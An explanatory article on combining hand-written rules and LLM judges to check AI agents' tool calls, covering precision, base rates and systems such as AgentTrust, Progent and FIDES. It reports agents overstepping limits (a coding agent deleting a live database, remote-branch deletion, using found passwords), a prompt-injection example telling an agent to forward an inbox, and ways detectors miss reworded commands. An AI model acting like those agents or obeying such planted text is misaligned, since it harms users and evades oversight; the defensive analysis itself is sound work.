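# Combining fixed rules and learned classifiers to check AI agents' actions: why it can work and when it fails

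## How an agent's action is checked before it runs

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The model itself produces only text. When part of that text is formatted as a request to a tool, known as a tool call, the program around the model runs the request and adds the result to the text the model continues from. Each tool call that an agent proposes is one action.

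Many organisations that deploy agents check proposed actions before they run. They often combine fixed, handwritten rules with models trained to recognise danger. The question is when the combination stops more harm than either part would alone, and how much harmless work it also stops.

### Why the check comes first

If a chatbot gives a bad answer, the user can ask again, but an agent's bad action changes something outside the conversation. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a paper on an open-source system for examining tool calls, points out that generating a new output does not undo a wrong deletion or take back a key already sent to an attacker's server.

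PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live customer database in this way. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which took one call and nine seconds. The cloud provider kept the backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The company worked from a three-month-old copy until the provider recovered the data two days later. The loss was not permanent, but the model could not have repaired it with anything it wrote next. A leaked password is worse in one respect, because changing it does not take back what a stranger copied while it still worked.

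### Attacks, over-eager agents and honest mistakes

Some harmful actions result from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. The model receives this material in the same stream of text as the user's request, and may follow the planted instructions as if they came from the user.

Other harmful actions involve no attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the checks in the company's coding agent, separates over-eager behaviour from honest mistakes. An over-eager agent pursues the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for instance by using a password it happened to find. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect and treats a shared resource as its own. The PocketOS deletion was both, since nobody had asked for it and the agent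 wrongly guessed that it would affect only the test environment. Anthropic also lists a fourth cause, a model that pursues a goal of its own. Yang, citing earlier work on agent failures, considers accidental harm more common than attack.

The cause of an unwanted action affects how it can be detected. An attacker may disguise a harmful action, whereas an over-eager agent's action usually looks like ordinary problem-solving and may be wrong only because the user never authorised it.

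### One action, two detectors

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a code repository. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and share remote ones through a server. The agent listed the remote branches, wrote a text pattern to select among them, and issued a command to delete every match. The user may have meant only the local branches.

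A detector examines an action like this and, in Yang's system, returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. The action runs after "allow" and also after "warn", so a warning about the branch deletion would not stop it. "Block" stops the action. "Review" passes it to a person, who may not be available. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests several such detectors together as a stack, the set of detectors that jointly decide on one action. Because "review" helps only if someone is there to look, the paper scores every result twice, counting "review" once as a stop and once as a failure to stop.

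A rule is a hand-written check that always gives the same answer to the same input. It may be a list of permitted tools or a pattern that the software looks for in the text of the action. The rule layer that Yang tested has 174 patterns, each with a verdict. In the branch example, a rule might return "block" for the command that deletes remote branches. Because the rule checks only the command and not the user's request, it would return "block" even if the user had named every branch and asked for its deletion. If no pattern matches an action, the default verdict in Yang's system is "allow".

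A learned detector's behaviour comes from training. Some learned detectors are small classifiers that score an action or a series of actions, and whoever runs the classifier sets the score above which it counts as harmful. Others are LLM judges, which are general language models given an action and instructions and asked for a verdict. The judge in AgentTrust rates each action for data exposure, effect on the system, risk to credentials, whether it exceeds its task, and whether it can be undone. The judge's answer to the same action may differ between runs.

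A judge's verdict on the branch deletion depends on the text it receives. Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages as well as the tool calls, and built it to block this case because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. In *Evaluate the Stack*, by contrast, Yang showed the judges the proposed action without the surrounding conversation. A judge in that position can recognise that a mass deletion on a shared server is dangerous in general but, like the rule, cannot tell whether this user wanted one.

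### Counting errors

A detector can miss a harmful action and let it through, or raise a false alarm and stop a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. Precision is the share of stopped actions that were harmful.

Here are invented counts for a detector that looks rather good.

| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
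|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| All actions | 118 | 9,902 | 10,020 |

The check misses 2 of the 20 actions it should stop, a miss rate of 10%, and stops 100 of the 10,000 legitimate ones, a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its precision is only about 15%, because 18 of its 118 stops are correct and the other 100 block legitimate work.

Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic. One percent of a very large number of harmless actions is simply more than 90% of a very small number of harmful ones. If h is the share of actions that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

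precision = h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f]

When the same detector is tested on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, it stops 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, so its precision is now 99%.

The formula also shows that, for the detector in the table, cutting false alarms can raise precision more than reducing misses. If the detector missed nothing, precision would rise only from 15% to 17%. Raising it to 50% would require cutting the false alarms from 100 to 18, a false-alarm rate of 0.18%. *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) concludes that the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that watches computer systems for intruders. It gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being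 ill.

Measurements on agents support this. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested detectors that search the record of an agent's finished session for signs that an attacker had redirected it. One of them, a simple statistical classifier, flagged 77% of the hijacked sessions and 19% of the rest. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. That figure depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. At the same 2% rate, precision would be 0.117 if the harmless sessions were all ordinary ones and 0.039 if they were all easy to mistake for attacks. The problem rarely shows up in published tests because attacks are much more common in them. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and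 86% of the test cases.

The same study ran AlignmentCheck, a publicly released LLM judge, with two different underlying models on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. With Llama 3.3 70B the judge flagged 90% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%. Detection hardly moved, and got slightly worse if anything, but precision at a 2% attack rate went from 0.096 to 0.320. (This does not rank the two models in general. On a second benchmark, AgentDrift, the Sonnet version had the lower precision.)

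Precision also drops when failures are rare, even if no attacker is involved. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 0.97 to 0.99 for detecting failed agent runs, on data in which 87% of the runs failed. By the paper's calculation, precision at a false-alarm rate of 10% would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did.

The rate of harmful actions in ordinary use is harder to estimate. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from customers, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Most of those were presumably harmless too, since even an email to a customer counts as irreversible. For a more extreme figure from conventional computer security, *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts corresponded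 to true attacks. Another 49% were false alarms even though the rules worked as written, because the activity they matched turned out to have a legitimate business reason.

Low precision also tires the people who handle "review" verdicts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and warns that people who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention.

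### The argument for using both

Axelsson traces the idea of combining two kinds of detector to two 1988 publications, which proposed joining the two main methods of intrusion detection: matching known attacks and spotting unusual behaviour. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe for software developers, is a present-day version. A language model classifies user-submitted text, and hard rules then look for such things as email addresses and banned words. In the worked example, the model classes a friendly product comment as safe, but a rule changes the verdict to "block" because the comment contains an email address. The rules decide clear-cut cases and leave ambiguous ones to the model. The recipe is for content moderation, but Yang describes rules plus LLM judges as a common combination for checking agents' actions as well.

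Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. **Rules are precise.** When a rule stops an action, the action usually deserved it. Yang (2026), in the second *AgentTrust* paper, calls rules fast, cheap, auditable and "high-precision on the threats they were written for". The last few words of that carry a good deal of weight.

2. **Learned detectors generalise.** They recognise harmful actions that nobody put on a list, including those that look just like harmless ones. Yang's example is a pair of web requests with the same form, one of which sends routine usage data while the other sends stolen files.

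3. **Their errors fall on different cases.** In *Evaluate the Stack*, the rule layer missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If the errors are independent, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely, both should miss about 13.4% × 10.5% = 1.4%. If every action that the judge missed were also one that the rules missed, the figure would be 10.5%, and the rules would have caught nothing that the judge did not.

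4. **The way the stack combines verdicts keeps both strengths.** If a "block" from either detector is enough to stop an action, a harmful action has to get past both. But a harmless action then has to get past both as well. Two detectors with a false-alarm rate of 1% each can between them stop up to 2% of harmless actions, and at the proportions in the table above that would be 200 false alarms for at most 20 harmful actions caught.

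## What makes a rule precise, and what it cannot see

The first premise is that rules are precise, meaning that most of the actions they stop are harmful. Rules are deterministic (the same input always gets the same answer) and auditable (a person can look up afterwards which rule fired and why). These two properties are easy to mistake for precision, but a rule can have both and still stop many harmless actions.

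Suppose a rule blocks every command that deletes a remote branch, and a team deletes its merged branches every Friday. The rule blocks those commands every week, and the log records that rule as the reason each time, but almost everything the rule blocks is legitimate work.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026) measured something similar in *ToolGuardian*. Their system vets third-party tools before an agent may use them, by gathering facts about each tool and applying logical rules to those facts. One rule, for example, refuses any tool that can both run shell commands and reach the network. They tested the system on eight harmless tools and eight malicious variants with unchanged descriptions. When the facts came from each tool's description, system calls and observed effects, the rules judged 88% of the tools correctly. The published scores imply that they refused six of the eight malicious tools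 and none of the harmless ones. Adding facts from the tools' source code exposed more risky behaviour, but the rules, though just as deterministic and auditable as before, also began to refuse harmless tools with powerful abilities.

In a second test, on 20 tool-use scenarios, the logical rules made no mistakes, and neither did a conventional scoring program or an LLM given the same facts and policy. Good facts and a complete policy were enough for all three. The only benefit determinism added was that the same input would always produce the same answer.

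### From command to verdict

AgentTrust's rule layer is an example of where a rule's precision has to come from. In the version Yang described in May 2026, an action goes through four steps.

1. **Normalising.** A command line accepts many spellings of the same command, so a dangerous command need not contain the text that a rule looks for. Nine rewriting procedures turn disguised commands into plain ones, for example by replacing a variable with its value. They only edit text and never run any of it, since running it could do the damage. The original and every rewritten version go on to the next step.
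2. **Matching.** A set of 42 patterns picks out risky features that concern files, the shell, the network or credentials.
3. **Applying the policy.** Each of 170 rules has a pattern, a risk level, a verdict and, where needed, a list of the action types it covers. One rule blocks commands that download a script and run it unread. Another warns about `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights.
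4. **Returning a verdict.** The most severe verdict from any matching rule, on any version of the command, wins. If nothing matches, the action runs.

Because the worst verdict wins, an extra rewriting procedure can uncover a danger but never hide one. It can of course add false alarms.

A rule's precision depends on how well its patterns separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Yang's benchmark includes pairs of cases that test this. For example, `rm -rf ./node_modules` deletes a folder of code libraries that a programmer can download again, so the correct verdict is "allow". `rm -rf /` tries to delete everything on the machine, so the correct verdict is "block". A pattern that matches only `rm -rf` stops both commands, while one that also checks the path can block only the second.

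For some actions, no pattern can do this, because the difference is not in the text. One command in the benchmark uploads whatever data another program passes to it, and it looks the same whether that data is a harmless log or a confidential file. Yang's rules allowed it, although the correct verdict was "review". They also allowed the installation of a package with a misspelled name, a common disguise for malicious software. A rule cannot recognise the misspelling without a list of genuine package names.

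### What the benchmark scores measure

Yang's first benchmark has 300 cases, 50 in each of six risk categories. The rule layer returned the correct verdict on 95.0% of them. It missed 5.4% of the dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 2.3% of the harmless ones, which comes to seven misses and three false alarms. (A warning about a harmless action counts as a false alarm here, although the action would still run.)

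Yang also tested a list of 50 patterns for well-known dangerous commands. It raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions, so a rule set can be perfectly precise on a benchmark and still be nearly useless. AgentTrust's larger rule set catches far more but raises a few false alarms.

Even a few false alarms may be too many when harm is rare. If one action in 100 were harmful, the formula from the previous section would give AgentTrust's rules a precision of about 29%, assuming all the false alarms were stops. The true false-alarm rate is also quite uncertain, since three false alarms in 133 harmless cases are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 6.5%.

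A more basic problem with the 95.0% is that Yang wrote the 300 cases, labelled them and used them to develop the rules, so the score doesn't measure how well the system handles new cases. In Yang's record of earlier versions, the score on these cases rose from 44.3% with 22 rules to 94.0% with 68 and 97.7% with 86. Nearly doubling the number of rules to 170 brought no further gain. The system then scored 97.0%, even with the help of four extra rules that match the made-up web addresses in the benchmark. The 95.0% leaves those four out.

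The second benchmark looks like the remedy. After freezing the rules, Yang wrote 630 further cases, and the reported score on them is 96.7%. But whenever one of the new cases exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the test. It is as if students could correct their wrong answers before the exam was marked. Yang is open about this and does not present the 96.7% as a score on unseen cases. The score from before the corrections would have been the informative one. (A separate comparison in the same paper gives 95.4% for the rules on these 630 cases, with 2.1% false alarms and 6.4% misses.)

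The 630 cases are more useful for comparing versions of the system. When Yang switched off the rewriting procedures, which undo disguises, the miss rate rose from 6.4% to 15.7%. Yang later measured a false-alarm rate of 22.4% on actions unlike those the rules had been written for.

### When a rule fires on a safeguard

Rules did much worse in a test by people who had not written them. Agent skills are packages of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched these packages for lines that reduce human oversight, such as instructions to proceed without asking the user. They labelled about 2,100 lines, then ran two open-source scanners, one from Cisco and one from NVIDIA, on the skills containing them.

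Using rules alone, Cisco's scanner flagged 1.6% of the oversight-reducing lines and NVIDIA's flagged 28%. On a subset of 400 lines, Cisco's precision was 0.14, based on only about seven flags, and NVIDIA's was 0.21. Both scanners can also use an LLM, but precision stayed below 0.4 with GPT-5.4 enabled.

The low catch rates are partly an unfair measure of the scanners, which are meant to find malicious skills. Most of the lines Sanko and Tian were looking for are conveniences, written so that a workflow can run without interruption. Yang claimed only that rules are precise on the threats they were written for, and these rules were not written to find such lines.

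The false alarms are harder to excuse, because about a quarter of the flags fell on lines that *add* oversight. The range was 23% to 29%, except for Cisco's scanner with the LLM, at 13%. One of NVIDIA's rules, meant to catch agents that act with too much autonomy, fires on both "do not auto-approve" and the opposite instruction. The rule is deterministic and anyone can see why it fired, but it treats an instruction that adds oversight as one that removes it.

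Accounting for the word "not" would fix this case but not every case. In an example from Sanko and Tian, the words "without confirmation" appear twice in the same file, once under "Workflow", where they tell the agent to skip a check, and once under "Never", where they forbid this. A rule that checks one line at a time cannot tell the two apart. When Sanko and Tian gave GPT-5.4 each line with its surroundings and their own definition of reduced oversight, its precision was 0.71 and it caught 61% of the lines. The scanners had consulted the same model, so much of their trouble came from the question they asked it.

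### Recognising harm, or limiting what can happen

All the action-checking rules discussed so far describe bad actions. Rules can instead list what the agent may do and block everything else. When no rule matches an action, AgentTrust lets it run, so a gap in the rules leads to a miss, whereas a list of permissions blocks it, so a gap leads to a false alarm.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the second sort, with rules that allow or forbid particular tools with particular arguments. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy is expanded to allow both, then narrowed to allow Slack messages only to the user. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox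 to a stranger. Because no rule allows the agent to send email, the system blocks the attempt without having to recognise it as an attack.

Since every task needs different permissions, an LLM drafts the policy and proposes changes as the agent works. A planted instruction could mislead that LLM too. Shi and colleagues therefore check each change with a solver, a program that settles logical questions mechanically. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

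A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy change needs approval if the new policy allows anything the old one did not. In their tests, 6% of changes needed approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

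Permissions cannot prevent harm when the task requires the harmful action. An agent asked to choose a product stays within its permissions even if an attacker persuades it to choose the wrong one. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which reviews Progent, adds that the system's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that writing these by hand is error-prone. Having an LLM write the policies saves work, but the deterministic check then enforces the LLM's prediction of what the task needs.

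Another way to limit an agent is to track where its data came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text made from both. Before each tool call, the system checks the labels against fixed policies. One policy permits a consequential action only if the decision to take it was based on trusted data. Another permits sending information only to people who may read it.

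In an ordinary agent, the first policy blocks every consequential action once a single untrusted email enters the context. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context. The main model refers to the text by a variable name, and a separate model without tools reads the contents when necessary. Costa and colleagues measured how much this reduces performance on AgentDojo when there are no attacks. The figures are for GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

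| Tasks completed, no attack | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The stronger model o1 did better with FIDES, completing 68% of the travel tasks. But some of the loss is inherent in the policy. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Planted instructions work the same way, and the policy blocks both.

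In return, no attacks succeeded with policies in force, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary agent without them. The benchmark's automatic scoring had counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues reclassified them after inspection. They had also marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks use, and someone labelling a real company's data would not have that list. FIDES covers only direct flows of data, so an outsider who can watch which tools the agent calls might still infer something confidential.

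CaMeL is a similar design from 2025. According to Shi and colleagues, it works out the program's steps from the user's request alone, so untrusted data cannot change them, but it requires rebuilding the agent and makes it somewhat less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts it with a sandbox, which restricts the system resources an agent can reach. If the sandbox permits email, a misled agent can still leak data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks each tool call against the origin of its data.

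*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the most rigorous of these systems, also gives the clearest evidence that a check can be correct without being precise. Its policies are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Sankar and colleagues proved that the check allows a call only if the policy does. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and guarded agents made none. But the proof does not establish that the policy itself is right. Of the 1,702 calls that the guard stopped, 164 were stopped only because of two rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy. On a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks completed also fell, from 53.1%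 to 12.5%.

### Which policies a check can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies mathematically what systems like these can enforce in general. In Ray's model, a gate examines each proposed action together with the record of past actions, and decides before the action runs. To enforce a policy, the gate must stop every violation (no misses) and never block or change an action by an agent that would have complied anyway (no false alarms).

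Ray proves that a gate can do this for a policy P if and only if

P is a safety property, and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π]

A policy is a safety property if every violation of it happens at a definite point and cannot be undone afterwards. Good(P) is the set of histories that have not yet reached such a point. The second condition is that the gate can recognise those histories using its memory, the comparisons it can make (T) and the facts it receives from outside (Π). If both conditions hold, the gate tracks the history and refuses any step that would take it outside Good(P). If the first condition fails, some forbidden course of events has no single step at which it becomes forbidden, and a gate that never blocks a compliant agent would have to allow every step of it.

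"Every payment is eventually confirmed" is a policy of this kind. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow, so it may block a payment the agent would have confirmed or allow one that is never confirmed. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the policy, but a gate must allow or block the payment when it is proposed.

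Ray's main example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. Two of its policies are enforceable: a daily spending cap per recipient, and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. For the cap, the gate keeps a running total s for each recipient and day, and allows a payment v if s + v ≤ c, where c is the cap. A third policy forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. The gate can look up the recipient, but whether the text contains personal data depends on its meaning, which only a fallible judge can assess. The theorem assumes that facts from outside are correct, but in practice a rule that blocks whenever a judge reports personal data is no more precise than the judge.

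Auditing also has theoretical limits. If a policy language has two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can determine, for every set of rules, whether the rules will ever block anything. A program can determine this for simpler languages, which can still express caps and withdrawn access.

Ray shows that, where judgement is unavoidable, the available information determines the lowest false-alarm rate a detector can reach at any given miss rate. A combination of detectors may do better than each of its members, but it cannot go below that minimum if they all use the same information. Extra information can lower the minimum.

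Ray tested one such piece of information on 123 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair differed only in whether the instruction behind the action came from the user or from a tool's output, so a detector that receives only the action can do no better than chance. A judge with 7 billion parameters that also received the source rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 96.7% of the pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion managed 56.1%, a small but statistically significant gain over chance. One with half a billion scored 50%, no better than chance, even though it also received the source. FIDES's labels make the same distinction without a judge, provided that someone has labelled the sources correctly.

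## What it means for a learned detector to generalise

The second premise is that learned detectors recognise harmful actions that nobody put on a list. How strong a claim this is depends on how those actions differ from the detector's training examples.

An agent's action may differ from the detector's training examples only in its wording. A bank transfer to a stranger is the same transfer whether the agent writes it as a structured tool call, a line of Python or a shell command. The action may also pose a new kind of danger, as when a detector trained on examples of destructive deletions has to classify a database query that copies the customer table to an outside server. Or the setting may be new. A filter trained on chat messages may detect a request for help with fraud, but when it is used to check an agent's actions, it has to classify a tool call that pays an invoice.

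Success at one kind of generalisation is weak evidence of success at the others, and readers can rarely tell from a single test score which kind the test measured.

### The same danger in new words

*ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tests whether a detector's answers change when the same action is written in a different form. It takes 1,938 recorded steps from AgentDojo and from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, and uses a program to rewrite the action in each step as Python and as a shell command. The program then translates each version back to check that it matches the original. The user's request, the history and the correct verdict stay the same, so any change in a detector's answers beyond random variation must come from the form of the action.

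For two LLM judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, no error rate moved by more than 3.4 percentage points. Four of the five detectors built specially for agents did much worse. When the actions were shell commands, their false-alarm rates on AgentDojo rose by 21 to 47 points. One of the four, TS-Guard, had learned from structured tool calls. Its false-alarm rate went from 7.8% to 29%, while the share of harmful actions it caught rose by only 6.6 points. The other three were weak to begin with, partly because their developers meant them to judge plans or whole sessions. (AgentDoG already stopped 63% of the harmless actions in their original form.)

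The fifth detector, StepGuard, hardly changed, although it was also trained on structured calls. Its training examples paired the same context with different actions, which may have taught it to attend to the action itself. Demirkiran and Ernstberger caution that five detectors are too few to tell.

A forty-line program can reverse these particular rewritings by translating the command back into a structured call before the detector processes it, which restores the original verdict. AgentTrust's rule layer does something similar when it undoes disguises, but both methods work only for forms that somebody anticipated.

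The choice of detector matters a great deal when attackers deliberately reword their attacks. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, tested detectors for GovTech, which runs a shared guardrail for Singapore's public-service chatbots. They used 770 harmless prompts from real users, including some that look like attacks, and 159 attacks from an automated attacker. The counts below are calculated from the precision and catch rates they published.

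| Detector | Attacks caught (of 159) | Harmless prompts stopped (of 770) | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (small classifier) | 25 | 37 | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI (small classifier) | 63 | 133 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (LLM trained for safety) | 117 | 15 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (LLM judge) | 138 | 30 | 1.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (LLM judge) | 146 | 37 | 2.02 |
| GPT-5.1 (LLM judge) | 125 | 3 | 4.04 |

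PromptGuard and Gemini 3 Flash blocked the same number of harmless prompts, but Gemini caught almost six times as many attacks and took about fifty times as long. GovTech deployed Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which had a precision of 82% in a test where 17% of the prompts were attacks. If 1% of prompts were attacks, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18%.

Part of the judges' success came from their instructions, which tell the judge to set aside any fictional or academic framing, classify what the user really wants, and criticise its own draft verdict before deciding. With every model that Le and colleagues compared, these instructions gave a better balance of precision and catch rate than those in OpenAI's guardrail library, which ask for a verdict directly. But the instructions also describe several of the kinds of attack in the test. The study is therefore good evidence that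 light LLM judges recognise known kinds of attack in unfamiliar wording. It shows much less about kinds that nobody had thought of, and nothing directly about tool calls, since all the test cases were prompts.

### Trying to prove that no wording gets through

A test can only sample the ways of wording something. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove that a classifier catches a whole region of harmful inputs at once. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, using the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each classifier turns a text into a long list of numbers, x, and its last step computes a score

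f(x) = σ(w · x + b)

where training has fixed w and b, and σ is an increasing function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The text counts as toxic if the score is above a threshold τ.

Kezins and colleagues computed x for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around the results, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ in each dimension i. Because σ is increasing, the lowest score in the box is σ(z), where

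z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If σ(z) is above τ, the classifier catches everything in the box, including texts that nobody has written yet.

No classifier passed, even with several smaller boxes in place of the single large one. These failures do not necessarily mean that the classifiers would miss real toxic texts. The failing point in a box may not correspond to any real text, and Kezins and colleagues cannot convert it back into text. The box around GPT-2's toxic texts also contained many harmless ones, so even a perfect classifier would have failed the test. A second method describes the toxic texts with overlapping bell curves instead of boxes and gives a probability instead of a guarantee. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, it certified coverage of 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

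Even a successful proof would cover only the neighbourhood of known examples. A new kind of danger could lie outside every box.

### New kinds of danger

Published scores tend to exaggerate how well detectors handle unfamiliar attacks, because the test cases usually come from the same datasets as the training cases. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect in classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. It used about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

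Fomin's classifier had an AUC of 0.996 when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on that one, AUC fell to 0.912. The classifier therefore ranked 8.8% of pairs of one positive and one negative prompt in the wrong order, up from 0.4%. Across four language models, AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

The classifiers had partly learned to recognise the datasets. Eleven of the 17 datasets in this test (Fomin had merged two of the original 18) contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could infer the label from a prompt's style. Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, did not close the gap.

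The average also doesn't show that a classifier of this type may do very well on one unfamiliar dataset and very badly on another. *Latent Undertow* (2026) repeats the exercise with 29 datasets and finds that accuracy depends mainly on which dataset is left out, not on the classifier's design. The standard deviation across left-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, against about 0.01 in the ordinary test.

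The main evidence on agents' actions comes from the second *AgentTrust* paper. Yang built a new set of 189 actions independently of the rules and checked it for overlap with the earlier benchmarks. The set covers cloud credentials, build systems, software packages, databases, monitoring, network traffic and changes to files and shells. A second annotator, who was not an author, labelled the actions again without seeing the first labels. The two sets of labels had a Cohen's κ of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

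| Detector | Correct verdicts | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 48.1% | 52.9% | 22.4% |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 56.1% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 5.7% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.7% | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 1.1% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 4.6% | 1.7% |

The percentages fit a set with 87 dangerous actions, 58 harmless ones, and others where the right answer was a warning or a review. The rules therefore missed 46 dangerous actions, while the three best judges missed one, two and four. The gap between the rules and these judges is large, but the differences among the three judges are too small to rank them. Yang also concludes that a more capable judge mainly raises fewer false alarms, because even the weakest catches what the rules miss. Haiku doesn't fit that conclusion,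 because it raised no false alarms but missed ten dangerous actions.

On the earlier set of 630 cases, which Yang scored with a patched version of the rules, the rules instead did better than the best judge alone, with 95.4% of verdicts correct against 91.0%. So the judges' accuracy fell far less than the rules' when the cases changed.

The 189 actions were new to the rules, but much less clearly new to the judges. General language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which very probably includes plenty about stolen cloud credentials and fake software packages. The test therefore cannot distinguish recognising a new kind of danger from knowing about an old one that the rule-writer left out. Knowing about old dangers is still useful to someone deploying an agent, but it gives no assurance that the judges would catch a danger nobody has described yet.

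### Which dangers need a model

Yang explains the gap by dividing dangers into two types. A lexical danger has a fixed signature, such as the setting that makes a storage folder public. A semantic danger looks like ordinary work, and judging it requires knowing where data is going, what it contains or why the agent wants it. Yang argues that rules can handle lexical dangers, but that writing more rules will never cover the semantic ones.

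The extra cloud rules in the table were a test of this. Yang wrote them using separate development cases, then ran them on the 189 actions. They cut the miss rate by about 20 points, but accuracy stayed at 29% for databases, 50% for software packages and 59% for monitoring. Opus 4.8 scored 86%, 80% and 78% on the same three categories.

Yang calls the limit structural, but the experiment can't show that. Two of the five categories Yang labels semantic, network traffic and build systems, improved by 13 and 12 points with the new rules. One author's unsuccessful attempt also doesn't show that better rules are impossible.

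The argument holds for a narrower group of cases that Yang describes, in which an engineer repairing a fault and a thief use exactly the same command to read a stored password. But in these cases, as in Ray's paired cases, a model that receives only the command does no better than a rule.

A model is worth using where the evidence is in the command but takes too many forms to list. Examples include an unfamiliar destination and a query that extracts a whole table when the task needed a few rows. The judges' high scores suggest that most of the semantic cases in the set were of this kind.

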